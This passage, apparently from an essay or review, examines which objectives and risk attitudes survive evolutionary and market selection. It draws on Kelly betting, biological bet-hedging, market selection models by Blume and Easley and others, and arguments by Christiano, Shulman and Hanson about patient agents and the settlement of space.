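After 100 rounds, the gambler survives in only about one world in three trillion, but averaged across all worlds, gamblers have 83 million times as much as Kelly bettors. Kelly bettors are therefore dominant in a typical world while gamblers are dominant in expectation, where the expectation is an average over real worlds instead of possible histories.

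Wei Dai pointed out to Hanson that a world picked at random will almost always contain the descendants of cautious agents, while an agent picked at random from all the worlds will probably be a descendant of gamblers. Dai connected the second way of picking with the self-indication assumption, which says that one should reason as if one were a random draw from all possible observers. Hanson accepted that gamblers would have the highest expected returns but saw little reason to expect anyone to observe their success.

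Hanson's answer is the better guide to what will happen in a single world. Gamblers can have a majority across worlds only if there are enough worlds for some gamblers to survive. By the survival formula, a thousand worlds are enough for about 24 rounds. If the other worlds are merely possible, the gamblers' fortunes in them don't exist, and Kelly bettors almost certainly end up with everything. The gamblers do have a majority if those worlds are real, but people in nearly every world will never see it.

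### Lineages that spread out

The gamblers in these examples die out because each of them puts all her winnings on one bet. A lineage of animals usually spreads its risks instead. Dai raised this objection to Hanson in the comments on *Evolved Desires*, questioning Sinn's assumption that a whole lineage shares the same luck. As a lineage grows, its members can move to different parts of the world or exploit different local niches. Once it has split into groups with separate risks, each group is like an individual flipping its own coin, and selection no longer favours caution.

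A small change to the 75% bet supports him. Suppose that a gambler who wins gives each of her two dollars to a different heir, and each heir then makes a separate bet. Let q be the probability that a lineage that starts with $1 eventually dies out. It dies out if the first bet loses, or if the first bet wins and both heirs' lineages later die out, so

q = 1/4 + (3/4) × q².

The solution below 1 is q = 1/3, so the lineage has a two in three chance of surviving forever. If it survives, it grows by about 50% a round in the long run. A gambler who stakes all her winnings on each bet faces the same odds every time, but she is certain to be ruined eventually.

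Starting with more than one dollar makes the lineage even safer. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) relies on each individual founding its own independent subpopulation. A lineage that starts with ten separate dollars dies out only if all ten subpopulations do, which has a probability of about one in 59,000.

Hanson replied that everyone agrees on near risk-neutrality towards independent risks, and that the open question is how selection treats the shared part. Mathematical ecology can say how much the shared part matters. Evans, Ralph and colleagues (2011), in *Stochastic population growth in spatially heterogeneous environments*, model a population that lives in several patches of habitat and moves between them. If there are n equally good patches and the population mixes rapidly and evenly among them, their results imply a long-run growth rate of

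μ − (σ²/2) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

where μ is the average growth rate in a patch, σ² is the variance of its fluctuations and ρ is the correlation between any two patches. As n increases, the term (1 − ρ)/n disappears, but ρ does not.

If the growth rate in each patch averages 0.3 with a variance of 1, a population in a single patch has a long-run growth rate of −0.2 and dies out. Across two uncorrelated patches, the long-run rate is 0.05, so the population survives even though neither patch could support it alone. With a correlation of 0.5 between patches, two are too few, but a hundred give a rate of almost 0.05. With a correlation of 0.6 or more, no number of patches is enough.

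Members of the population must also move between patches fast enough. If they move too slowly, most of them are usually in whichever patch has recently done best, and a bad spell there badly harms the population. Evans and colleagues describe an experiment by Matthews and Gonzalez, who varied the temperature of separate habitats of the single-celled organism *Paramecium aurelia*. When temperatures were uncorrelated across habitats, connected populations always lasted to the end of the experiment, while some unconnected ones died out.

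Spreading out can itself be a cautious choice. Suppose one patch has an average growth rate of 0.5 and another has 0.3, each with a variance of 1 and no correlation between them. Keeping the whole lineage in the better patch maximises its expected size, but its long-run growth rate is then zero. Keeping 60% in the better patch and 40% in the worse one gives the fastest long-run growth, at a rate of 0.16. Dai's argument therefore works best where spreading has no disadvantage, for example because the young have to leave a crowded home anyway. Where spreading means living in worse places, the lineages that spread are those that already behave as if they had log utility towards shared risks.

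Agents can also spread their risks over time. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, simulated populations of 5,000 individuals, who each chose between a sure payoff of 1.8 and a gamble that paid either 0.2 or 3.8, and 2 on average. A gene set the probability of taking the gamble. Each individual made 1, 2, 5 or 10 choices in its life and reproduced in proportion to its total payoff. The simulations ran for 2,000 seasons, with 100 repetitions of each setting.

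When luck was independent, gambling took over regardless of how many choices each individual made. The same happened when luck was weakly shared, with a 62.5% chance of success in good conditions and 37.5% in bad ones. When all gamblers had the same luck, populations whose members chose only once evolved to play safe. With five choices, the two options were about equally good. With ten, nearly all individuals gambled, because the results of ten shared gambles largely average out before reproduction.

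This agrees with Dai about everyday decisions, such as where to forage, but less so about rare and important ones, such as when to migrate or how many eggs to lay. Dai thought it hard to find even one shared risk that a lineage could escape only by accepting fewer expected descendants. A large lineage could avoid most shared risks by spreading out. The only exceptions he could think of were global disasters, such as a supernova or a large asteroid strike, which would kill cautious agents too.

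Some desert plants leave part of their seed dormant each year, which lowers their average growth but saves the lineage if a drought kills every seedling. According to Haaland and colleagues, biologists first used the idea of bet-hedging to explain these seeds. They also suggest that some birds may lay fewer eggs than would maximise their average success because a bad spring affects the whole population. These cases show that shared risks can shape particular behaviours, but not that they have made organisms generally cautious about how many descendants they leave.

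### Mixed attitudes to risk

A lineage that faces a shared risk can also gain if its members respond to it differently. In the running bet with a shared coin, the lineage does best by risking a quarter of its resources. This is easy if each member can divide its own resources, but many choices, such as whether to migrate, are all or nothing. The lineage then needs a quarter of its members to take the risk and the rest to stay safe. If they all have the same attitude to risk, they all choose the same option, and the lineage grows by a factor of 1.2 or 1.095 instead of 1.212.

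The gain from diversity is larger when the two options are more evenly matched. In an example from Heller and Nehama, the safe option gives one offspring, while the risky one gives either 4 or 0.25, depending on a fair coin toss that everyone shares. If everyone chooses the same option, the population's long-run growth factor is 1, whichever option it is. If half the population takes the risk, the average number of offspring is 2.5 after a good toss and 0.625 after a bad one, so the long-run growth factor is the square root of 2.5 × 0.625, or 1.25.

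The best share of risk-takers depends on the choice the population faces. Under Heller and Nehama's condition, that share falls steadily from 100% to zero as the safe option's payoff rises from the gamble's harmonic mean to its arithmetic mean.

Differences in risk aversion can produce this pattern without any coordination. Each member gambles if its certainty equivalent for the gamble is higher than the safe payoff, so as the safe payoff rises, more members choose it, starting with the most cautious. In the best mixture, the boldest member is risk-neutral and the most cautious has constant relative risk aversion of γ = 2, which means it values every gamble at its harmonic mean.

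The exact mixture is complicated because members between the two extremes make choices that no ordinary utility function can reproduce, but a simple mixture comes very close. If members have constant relative risk aversion, with γ spread evenly between 0 and 2, the running bet gives the following results for different safe options.

| Safe factor | Best share of risk-takers | Share in the even mixture | Growth if all have log utility | Growth of the even mixture |
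|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 75% | 76% | 1.095 | 1.107 |
| 1.095 | 50% | 50% | 1.095 | 1.145 |
| 1.20 | 25% | 24% | 1.200 | 1.212 |

Heller and Nehama tested the even mixture on 10.7 million randomly generated choices between a safe and a risky option. The best possible policy grew by a factor of about 1.425 per generation. A population with log utility grew 2.1% less than this per generation, the smallest loss for any population whose members were all alike. A risk-neutral population lost 7.7%, one in which everyone had γ = 2 lost 7.6%, and one that always chose the safe option lost 29.8%. The even mixture lost 0.14%. Mixtures with more bold or more cautious members lost just under 1%, less than half the loss from log utility. The ranking was similar under 30 other ways of generating the choices.

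At a disadvantage of 2% per generation, a lineage with log utility would fall to half the size of one with the even mixture in about 35 generations. The usual claim that selection on shared risks favours log utility therefore holds only if members can divide their resources or must all have the same preferences.

Heller and Nehama cite life-insurance data that put about 80% of people's relative risk aversion between 0 and 2. The data fit the theory only loosely, because the theory concerns gambles over numbers of offspring in which the whole lineage shares the result, while life insurance protects a family's finances against one person's death. The model also offers only one risky option at a time. With several, a lineage could diversify by dividing its members among them, and Heller and Nehama leave open which mixture of risk attitudes would then be best.

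A lineage can reach the right mixture in other ways. Every member could choose at random with the right probabilities, and *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* notes that uncertain environments can favour a gene that randomises behaviour like this. Members could also try to maximise their own offspring relative to the average of their generation. In the example with 4 or 0.25 offspring, if only 10% of the population gambles, a gambler averages 1.67 times the generation's mean and a safe player 0.93 times. More members would then gamble until half of them did, at which point both options average 1 times the mean. But members can only choose this way if they know what the others are doing, which Heller and Nehama consider implausible for most of our evolutionary past.

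### When several objectives can survive

In Heller and Nehama's model, one genotype produces the whole range of attitudes to risk, and bold parents are no more likely than cautious ones to have bold children. The result depends on this. In the example where gamblers have 4 or 0.25 offspring, 80% of the new generation have gambling parents after a good toss and 20% do after a bad one, but half of the new generation gambles either way. A good toss therefore never leaves the lineage with too many gamblers when a bad one follows.

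If bold parents had only bold children, there would be two separate lineages. Each would have a long-run growth factor of 1, so neither would have a lasting advantage, but their shares of the population would swing widely. After 100 generations, there would be about a 76% chance that one lineage made up more than 99% of the population, with either equally likely to dominate. In the running bet with a safe factor of 1.2, the bold lineage would lose. In both cases, a mixed lineage would eventually outgrow the other two.

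A lineage can take over because its members differ in their attitudes to risk. The lineage spreads a single inherited rule that produces different attitudes, so no one attitude takes over among the individuals. The winning population would contain risk-neutral agents, log-utility agents and more cautious ones, and an observer could not infer from any one of them what selection had favoured.

Separate lineages with different objectives can coexist for long periods if their growth rates differ little. In Heller and Nehama's simulation, a mixture concentrated around γ = 1 did almost as well as the even mixture, so selection would probably need thousands of generations to separate them. When agents with different objectives make identical choices, as some far-sighted agents with different final values do, selection can't favour one over another, and only chance can change their shares of the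 population.

Objectives can coexist stably only if each does better when it is rare. Heller and Nehama's argument that the fastest-growing type takes over assumes that an agent's number of offspring doesn't depend on how common its type is, but this can fail when agents compete for the same opportunities. Suppose that risk-takers in the running bet have separate coins and that safe players always grow by a factor of 1.2. If the risk-takers' average growth factor stayed at 1.3, they would take over. But if they all hunt the same prey, so that their average falls steadily from 1.3 when they are rare to 1.1 when everyone takes the risk, they spread only until they make up half the population, because beyond that point safe players grow faster.

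## Does trade between agents change which objectives survive?

When risk-takers hunt the same prey, each extra one lowers the others' returns. Trade has a similar effect through prices. Investors who want a claim that pays out if it rains tomorrow bid up its price, so each investor's return depends on the others' beliefs and wealth. In the 1950s the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that markets move resources towards those who act as a good decision-maker would, whether or not they reason that way. *Evolution and market behavior* (Blume and Easley, 1992) was among the first papers to formally test this idea, now called the market selection hypothesis.

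### Investors who all save the same share

The simplest model has two possible states each period, A and B. Investors can buy claims that pay one unit only if A happens, or claims that pay one unit only if B happens. The total payout is the same in both states, so the only risk is about who receives it.

An investor with log utility divides her savings between the claims in proportion to the probabilities she gives the two states, whatever the prices. If her beliefs are correct, this is the Kelly rule. Suppose A and B are equally likely. A realist knows this and puts half her savings on each claim, while an optimist thinks A has a probability of 0.6 and puts 60% of his savings on it. In each period, the ratio of her wealth to his is multiplied by 0.5/0.6 if A happens and by 0.5/0.4 if B does. The average logarithm of this factor is 0.0204, so her wealth typically grows about 2% a period relative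 to his. If they start with equal wealth, she typically has 7.7 times as much as he does after 100 periods.

That average is the relative entropy of the optimist's beliefs, a measure of how wrong they are:

I = Σ (true probability) × ln(true probability / believed probability),

where the sum runs over the states. It is zero for correct beliefs, 0.0204 for the optimist, and 0.087 for someone who thinks A has a probability of 0.7.

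In their later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley show that the price of each claim in this market is the average of the investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Wealth moves between investors exactly as a Bayesian would move probability between rival hypotheses. In 1992 they showed that an investor comes to dominate the market if she has log utility and correct beliefs and saves at least as large a share of her wealth as anyone else. They also found that investors with other utility functions can lose to others whose choices no rational preferences would produce.

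Bottazzi and Dindo (2013), in *Selection in asset markets*, show how this happens among myopic investors. With constant relative risk aversion γ, an investor divides her money between claims A and B in the ratio

(odds she gives A)^(1/γ) × (market odds of A)^(1 − 1/γ),

where the odds of A are its probability divided by that of B, and the market odds are the ratio of the two prices. Cautious investors stay close to the market odds. Those with γ below 1 bet more heavily on their disagreement with the market than a log investor would.

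Suppose the realist has γ = 0.4 and the optimist, who has log utility, owns nearly everything. The price of claim A is then about 0.6. B is underpriced, so the realist puts 65% of her money on it. The best division is half and half, and the optimist's 60% on A is closer to it, so she loses about 2.5% a period relative to him even though her beliefs are correct. She gains on him on average only while he has less than about 84% of the wealth. With this fair coin, a realist whose γ is above 0.5 gains on him on average at any price.

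When both investors' beliefs are wrong, caution can keep both in the market. In one of Bottazzi and Dindo's examples, A and B are again equally likely. The first investor gives A a probability of 0.25 and has γ = 2, and the second gives it 0.65 and has log utility. When the first owns nearly everything, the second does better by putting 65% on A. When the second owns nearly everything, the first does better by putting 44% on A. Wealth therefore moves back and forth between them indefinitely. If both had log utility, the second investor would take over the market.

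As risk aversion (γ) increases without limit, an investor's holdings approach the market's mix, so in this model she survives with a constant share of total wealth. At the other extreme, Bottazzi and Dindo say that risk-neutral investors disappear in finite time because they put everything on whichever claim looks underpriced.

That claim is too strong for a rich risk-neutral investor with correct beliefs. As long as she has at least a sixth of the wealth, she can take the other side of the optimist's bets and keep the price of A at 0.5, where she is willing to hold both claims. But bets at that price are fair, so she gains nothing on average. If she starts with half the wealth, she has only about an even chance of eventually owning nearly everything, whereas a realist with log utility is almost certain to.

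De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that "noise traders", who trade on mistaken beliefs, can thrive as a group even if each eventually fails. Blume and Easley reply that any fixed number of noise traders will eventually have almost none of the wealth. That is right in the long run, but a large group whose members take separate risks can stay ahead for a long time before then, as the gamblers who kept their own winnings did.

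### Investors who plan their saving

Those models fix how much everyone saves. The economist Alvaro Sandroni (2000), and later Blume and Easley in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), instead studied investors who plan their consumption over an unlimited future. They assumed that markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible course of events, and that total resources stay between fixed limits.

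Consider two investors. Investor 1 has discount factor β₁ and utility u₁(c₁) from consuming c₁, and she gives probability p₁ to a particular history of t periods. She buys claims on consumption after that history until the last unit is worth its price to her:

β₁^t × p₁ × u₁′(c₁) = k₁ × price,

where k₁ is a constant that depends on her wealth. Investor 2 satisfies the same kind of equation and faces the same price. Dividing one equation by the other removes the price:

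u₁′(c₁) / u₂′(c₂) = (k₁/k₂) × (β₂/β₁)^t × (p₂/p₁).

Now take logarithms and divide by t. The constants become negligible. If the states are independent from period to period, the law of large numbers turns the beliefs into relative entropies, and the left-hand side approaches s₂ − s₁, where each investor's survival index is

s = ln β − I.

If investor 2 has the higher index, the ratio of investor 1's marginal utility to investor 2's grows without limit. Investor 2's marginal utility cannot fall to zero, because he cannot consume more than the total resources, which are limited. Investor 1's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if her consumption shrinks to zero.

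Risk aversion does not appear in the index and affects only how fast the loser's consumption declines. With constant relative risk aversion, that consumption eventually shrinks at a rate of (s₂ − s₁)/γ₁ a period, so it falls half as fast with γ₁ = 2 as with log utility.

Patience can make up for wrong beliefs. If the realist has a discount factor of 0.96 and the optimist has one of 0.99, her index is ln 0.96 = −0.041 and his is ln 0.99 − 0.0204 = −0.030. He therefore takes over the market, and the price of claim A approaches his mistaken probability of 0.6. She would need a discount factor of about 0.97 to match him.

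Selection between the two agents is slow. If both agents have log utility and start with equal wealth, the optimist has about a 70% chance of being ahead after 100 periods, and needs about 1,000 periods for a 95% chance.

Planning also helps the bold realist with γ = 0.4, who lost ground when everyone saved the same share, because she saves more when prices are wrong. Suppose that she and the optimist both have a discount factor of 0.9 and that he again owns nearly everything. She still puts 65% of her savings on B. But cheap claims on B make saving attractive to her, so she saves 97% of her wealth each period while he saves 90%. She therefore gains about 5% a period relative to him, instead of losing 2.5%.

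The theorem does not cover exact risk neutrality, since it assumes that marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Blume and Easley describe a related result by Dutta and Radner about firms that maximise the expected discounted sum of their dividends, which is a linear objective. Even very patient firms of this kind almost surely fail in finite time, because they pay out everything above a certain reserve and a run of losses eventually exhausts it. Firms that follow some other rules have a chance of surviving forever, so after a long time nearly all the survivors may be firms that did not maximise profits. This result does not apply to an agent that wants the largest possible holdings at a distant date, because such an agent would have no reason to pay dividends before then.

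### When the economy grows

Lower risk aversion does help when total resources keep growing. If they grow at an average logarithmic rate of g a period, the equation for two investors with constant relative risk aversion gives the index

s = ln β − I − γg.

The agent with the highest index survives. Blume and Easley give an equivalent formula. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) also combines patience, accuracy and relative risk aversion into one index, but with the sign reversed, so the agent with the lowest value survives.

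With growth of 2% a period, an investor with γ = 0.5 has an advantage of 0.03 over an equally patient and accurate one with γ = 2. A discount factor of 0.99 gives about the same advantage over one of 0.96, and an advantage of this size would more than offset the optimist's mistaken belief about the coin.

The γ = 0.5 investor's advantage comes from saving. While the γ = 2 investor owns nearly everything, the interest rate has to be high enough for her to accept consumption that grows by 2% a period. Because she dislikes uneven consumption, the rate must be 4 percentage points higher than her impatience alone would require. At that rate, the γ = 0.5 investor chooses to consume little now and let his consumption grow by 8% a period. Blume and Easley point out that the same result would occur in an economy with no risk, so it is misleading to attribute it to attitudes to risk. In a shrinking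 economy, the investor with the higher γ has the advantage.

A growing economy favours far-sighted investors whose utility is nearly linear in consumption (low γ), because they are willing to delay consumption. A myopic investor who saves a fixed share gets no such benefit from a low γ.

Growth matters much less when investors differ only in their beliefs. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that markets still eliminate investors with less accurate beliefs if either total resources or relative risk aversion is bounded, but that this result cannot be extended much further.

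### When investors cannot bet against each other

The survival index also relies on complete markets. In an example from Blume and Easley, a realist and an optimist can save only by buying a single asset. The asset doubles in value each period, but the optimist always expects it to triple. Both have γ = 0.5 and a discount factor of about 0.35. The realist saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths of his, so the ratio of his wealth to hers grows by half each period. If they start with equal wealth, she has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods.

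The optimist is wrong every time, but his errors never cost him money because the market has no claim that would let the other trader bet that the asset will only double. In a more complicated version of the example, adding the missing claims reverses the outcome, and the optimist vanishes.

Optimism helps him only because his γ is below 1. An investor with γ = 2 who expected a higher return would save less, because she would feel able to consume more now. With log utility, the expected return would not affect saving.

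Borrowing limits can similarly protect people from their own mistakes. In *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Rieger (2018) simulates households that must put up collateral for their loans and finds that those with incorrect expectations survive.

In such markets, a planner with correct beliefs can lose to anyone who saves more, whatever their reason for saving. A myopic agent that always saves a large fixed share would do as well as a patient one.

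### Separating risk from timing

In ordinary utility functions, γ measures both dislike of risk and dislike of consumption that changes over time. Economists often separate the two with Epstein–Zin preferences, in which γ measures only risk aversion and ρ measures how strongly an investor resists moving consumption between periods.

Borovička's *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (2013 draft, published in 2020) studies two investors who have identical preferences of this kind but disagree about how fast the economy grows. QuantEcon's lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, based on the published paper, gives an example in which growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a year, the optimist overestimates average growth by half a point, and both investors have ρ = 0.67. The outcome depends on their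 shared level of risk aversion.

| Risk aversion γ | Outcome in the long run |
|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | Either investor may take over, depending on luck |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | The realist takes over |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both survive |
| Above 10.7 | The optimist takes over |

Both can survive because whichever agent falls far behind tends to recover. Suppose γ = 5 and the optimist is very poor, so that the realist sets the prices. He borrows until he holds 3.5 times his wealth in the risky asset. The extra risk premium adds 0.50 percentage points a year to his growth relative to hers, and the extra volatility subtracts 0.23. He also saves more because he expects a high return, which adds another 0.55. In total, his growth exceeds hers by about 0.83 points a year. If the realist is the poor one, the optimist pushes the price of the risky asset so high that she sells it short, and her growth exceeds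 his by about 0.79 points a year.

The formulas in the lecture imply that these two advantages always add up to

(d²/γ) × (1/ρ − 1/γ),

where d is the difference between the investors' growth forecasts in standard deviations, here 0.25. Both advantages can be positive only if γ is greater than ρ. With ordinary utility the two numbers are equal, so the sum is zero and one investor's advantage is the other's disadvantage.

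The optimist sometimes stays in the market only because he chooses to save more than the realist. At γ = 2, a poor optimist would lose about 0.5 points a year to the realist if he saved the same share as she does, but he gains about 0.5 points a year by saving more. Very low risk aversion is dangerous even for a far-sighted investor with correct beliefs. Borovička explains that such an investor chooses a very volatile portfolio when she becomes poor, which makes further large losses more likely.

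The model shows that the preferences common in a population affect whether accurate beliefs win. It does not show which preferences would win, because both investors have the same ones.

### Fixed investment rules

The results for planners assume that investors correctly foresee the price of every asset in every possible future. Evolutionary finance drops this assumption and studies competing investment rules directly, whatever the motives behind them. *Survival and Evolutionary Stability of the Kelly Rule* (Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, 2011) reviews the field. A generalised Kelly rule divides savings among assets in proportion to the share of total dividends each is expected to pay. One of the field's main results is that an investor who uses this rule displaces those who use other rules, provided everyone saves the same share and the dividend forecasts are correct. The rule requires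 no price forecasts, so an investor with good information about dividends can displace the others without planning ahead.

If nobody's forecasts are correct, several investors can survive. Bottazzi, Dindo and Giachini (2016), in *Long-run Heterogeneity in an Exchange Economy with Fixed-Mix Traders*, study this case with assets that last forever, so investors earn returns from both dividends and resale prices. They find that investors with different beliefs often coexist indefinitely, and that small changes in those beliefs do not change the result.

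For example, let one asset pay all the dividends in state A and another pay them all in state B, with the two states equally likely. One investor thinks A has a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.7, and each divides his savings accordingly. Both save 95% of their wealth. When the second investor owns nearly everything, most of the return on each asset comes from its resale price, which his own demand keeps steady. Only the small part that comes from dividends depends on the state. The first investor's wealth therefore changes as if he were a log investor in one-period claims who believed

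0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.685.

Bottazzi and colleagues call this his effective belief. It is closer to the true 0.5 than 0.7 is, so he gains about 1.4% a period. When he owns nearly everything instead, the second investor's effective belief is 0.415. That is closer to 0.5 than 0.4 is, so the second investor gains about 0.6% a period.

If both were far-sighted planners with log utility, each would bet more, so that his effective belief matched his actual one. The investor who believed 0.4 would then take over, because his belief is closer to the truth than 0.7. With fixed rules, the less accurate investor survives because his bets stay close to the market's, as a very risk-averse investor's would.

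## What happens when agents understand the selection process?

A trading rule can take over a market even if the traders who follow it don't know why it works. Agents that understand selection could instead work out which behaviour wins and adopt it, whatever their final values. If they all did this, those values might no longer affect how fast their lineages grow.

### Christiano's argument that selection favours patience

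Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argued that this would happen to agents that care about the distant future. Some people fear that competition must eventually strip away altruism. Christiano's reply has four steps:

1. Whatever an agent wants the distant future to be like, it can do more about it if it survives, defends itself and gathers resources.
2. A far-sighted agent that understands this will do all three as means to its end, so altruists and egoists with equally long horizons will compete equally hard.
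3. Each generation shapes the next, and those who care most about the future put the most effort into shaping it. They save more, may have more children, and use their political influence to change the institutions of the next century instead of winning today's disputes.
4. Selection therefore favours patience, and it does not discriminate between the final values of patient agents.

For example, one agent might want to fill the universe with happy people and another with copies of itself. To keep the second from expanding unchecked, the first will compete for resources too, or join with others to stop it, and use its resources to make people happy later.

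Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the ideas behind the first two steps. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate goals, such as staying alive and acquiring resources.

Suppose that patient altruists own 1% of all wealth, patient people who build shrines to themselves own another 1%, and less patient people own the rest. The two patient groups save 99% of their wealth each period, and everyone else saves 95%. After 100 periods, each patient group has 28% of all wealth, and after 200 periods each has 49%. The impatient majority is left with almost nothing, but the altruists and shrine-builders remain equal, so what the winners want depends largely on what patient agents wanted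 at the start. Christiano thinks that most people's wishes for the distant future are fairly altruistic, so he expects the future to be more altruistic than the present.

Luck can still make one patient group larger than the other. Suppose each group puts a quarter of its resources into the risky option of the running bet, and a separate coin decides each group's result. After 100 periods, there is an even chance that one group is at least about four times as large as the other. If the same coin decides both results, the groups stay equal. Groups with separate coins could also stay equal by agreeing to split all their gains and losses.

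### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to the settlement of space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to spread at about the same time through an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Locusts might seem certain to take almost everything, because they devote no resources to happiness.

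Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can keep up with the Locusts by also spending nothing on creating happy lives until they reach the most distant galaxies they can. Both civilisations would send out self-replicating probes, which would need huge amounts of data to navigate and to build more probes. Instructions to create happy lives later might increase this data by a billionth. Data storage would be a small part of a probe's mass, so the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which would matter far less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

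This works only if the reachable universe is finite. Over a trillion trillion light years, the same speed penalty would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts could surround them. But because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable, and over that distance the penalty is too small to matter.

The probes must also copy their instructions exactly. Shulman expects error-correcting codes to make harmful mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. Without these codes, the Eudaimonians' plan would be fragile, because the instructions to create happy lives have no effect during the expansion and selection would not remove probes that had lost them. If each copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing these instructions, only about 37% of probes would still have them after 10,000 generations.

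Finally, the Eudaimonians must be willing to postpone happiness. If pausing to enjoy each new settlement slowed their expansion by one part in a thousand, they would end up ten million light years behind. If growth compounds, a civilisation that spent 1% of its resources on happiness every period would, after 500 periods, be about 150 times smaller than a rival that spent nothing on it.

Hanson agreed that a civilisation could keep much of what it settled if it started with a large part of the frontier and used each settlement only after the frontier had moved too far away for that settlement to help. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming a probe to be patient is a different problem from finding a patient human. Another reader objected that the Eudaimonians might have to use all their resources for defence. Shulman replied that stars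 are very far apart, and that the Eudaimonians could at least use up their resources quickly.

### Hanson's prediction

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson instead predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. Evolution favours creatures that behave roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. Humans do this through a jumble of habits and appetites that they understand poorly and that evolved for particular conditions. An agent that knew directly that it wanted descendants could work out how to have them in varied and changing conditions.

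Hanson thinks this would happen under almost any social rules. If mobs punish people who break their norms, or a government decides who may reproduce, selection favours those who please the mob or the government in order to have descendants. He also thinks people can't escape selection by spreading their values in other ways. Someone might make the colour purple more popular, but if the habits that led her to do so leave her with fewer descendants, those habits will become rarer and purple will eventually decline too. He says the same of someone who builds a useful bridge but has fewer descendants as a result.

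Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain why understanding should make appetites unnecessary. In their model, an animal decides whether to accept an option, such as a meal. Its chance of reproducing successfully is p if it accepts and q if it refuses. It values success at 1 and also gets utility y from eating itself. If it estimates the difference p − q at δ, it eats when

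δ + y > 0.

Selection can adjust y but cannot correct the animal's estimates. The best y is the one for which

the average of p − q, when δ = −y, is 0.

The animal is then indifferent exactly when eating makes no difference to its success on average. The appetite only has to correct the animal's errors, so if its estimates are already right at that point, the best y is zero and it eats only because it knows that food helps it reproduce.

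In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal knows it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of it is pure noise between 0 and 1. The best y is then 1/3. The animal's chances of success are as follows.

| | No appetite (y = 0) | Appetite (y = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal that guesses q at random | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Animal that knows q | 55.6% | 50.0% |

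The appetite helps the ignorant animal and harms the one that understands its situation, because that animal now eats at every opportunity, however dangerous.

Appetites can also be strong when the animal already overrates food on average, because an appetite changes only close decisions. Suppose the true difference averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. An animal whose estimates average 0.4 overrates eating, since the truth averages 0.3. But when it thinks eating makes no difference, eating helps by 0.1 on average, so the best y is 0.2. If the animal's estimates are nearly useless, so that the true difference averages 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best y is 1, and the animal eats regardless of what it believes. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people cannot hold off blinking for more than a few seconds.

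They think evolution relies on appetites because knowledge is much harder to build in. A slightly stronger liking for carrots needs only a small mutation, whereas innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would need many mutations.

In the model, an animal with full understanding should care about reproductive success and not about eating, which supports Hanson's prediction that understanding will replace appetites. But the animal makes the same choices whether it wants descendants for their own sake or for the sake of something only they can achieve, so the model doesn't favour either Hanson's view or Christiano's.

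An altruist eventually wants to spend its resources on making people happy, while an agent that values only descendants keeps expanding. If the contest never ends, altruists that spend fall behind, and those that never spend don't achieve their goal. Hanson's prediction is therefore more plausible if the contest is endless, and Christiano's is more plausible if it ends, as in the race between the Eudaimonians and the Locusts.

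### Why attitudes to risk can still differ

Christiano's argument implies that far-sighted agents prefer more resources to fewer, but not that they agree about which gambles to take. Their attitudes to today's gambles depend on how they value very large amounts of resources, and learning about selection doesn't change that.

In the running bet with a shared coin, for example, an agent with a linear final value still puts everything at risk, even if it knows the theorems about long-run growth. After 200 periods, a log agent that started with the same amount has more than 600 million times as much as the linear agent in the median history. The linear agent knows this in advance but keeps its own policy, which gives it about 145,000 times as much on average as the log agent's policy would. Selection therefore still favours some agents over others when all of them understand it.

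Such agents should differ less over independent risks, because gambling is almost safe for a large lineage that pools the results of many separate bets.

Attitudes to risk are also connected to what agents want. Many personal wants are soon satisfied, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives examples that are not. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own ever more galaxies, as a collector does. Christiano says a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. An agent that held this view and could always turn resources into more happy people would be risk-neutral. Repeated shared risks would then select against it and favour patient agents whose utility was closer to logarithmic in resources. The altruists and the shrine-builders stay equal only if they value additional resources in the same way.

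A limit on what anyone can win would reduce this difference, because even agents with linear values become cautious when they can safely reach the limit. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for altruists who expect to reach a limit than for those who expect to keep growing.

### When values change between generations

Christiano accepts that selection has not worked this way in the past, partly because values change from one generation to the next. People can extend their influence through their children, but children form their own values. A foundation can grow only by hiring staff, who gradually shift its aims towards their own.

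Even slow drift can cancel the advantage of patience. Suppose 2% of the patient savers' wealth passes each period to heirs who save only 95%. The patient savers then end up with about half of all wealth instead of nearly all of it. If more than about 4% passes to such heirs each period, patience dies out, because the patient savers lose more to these heirs than they gain by saving more.

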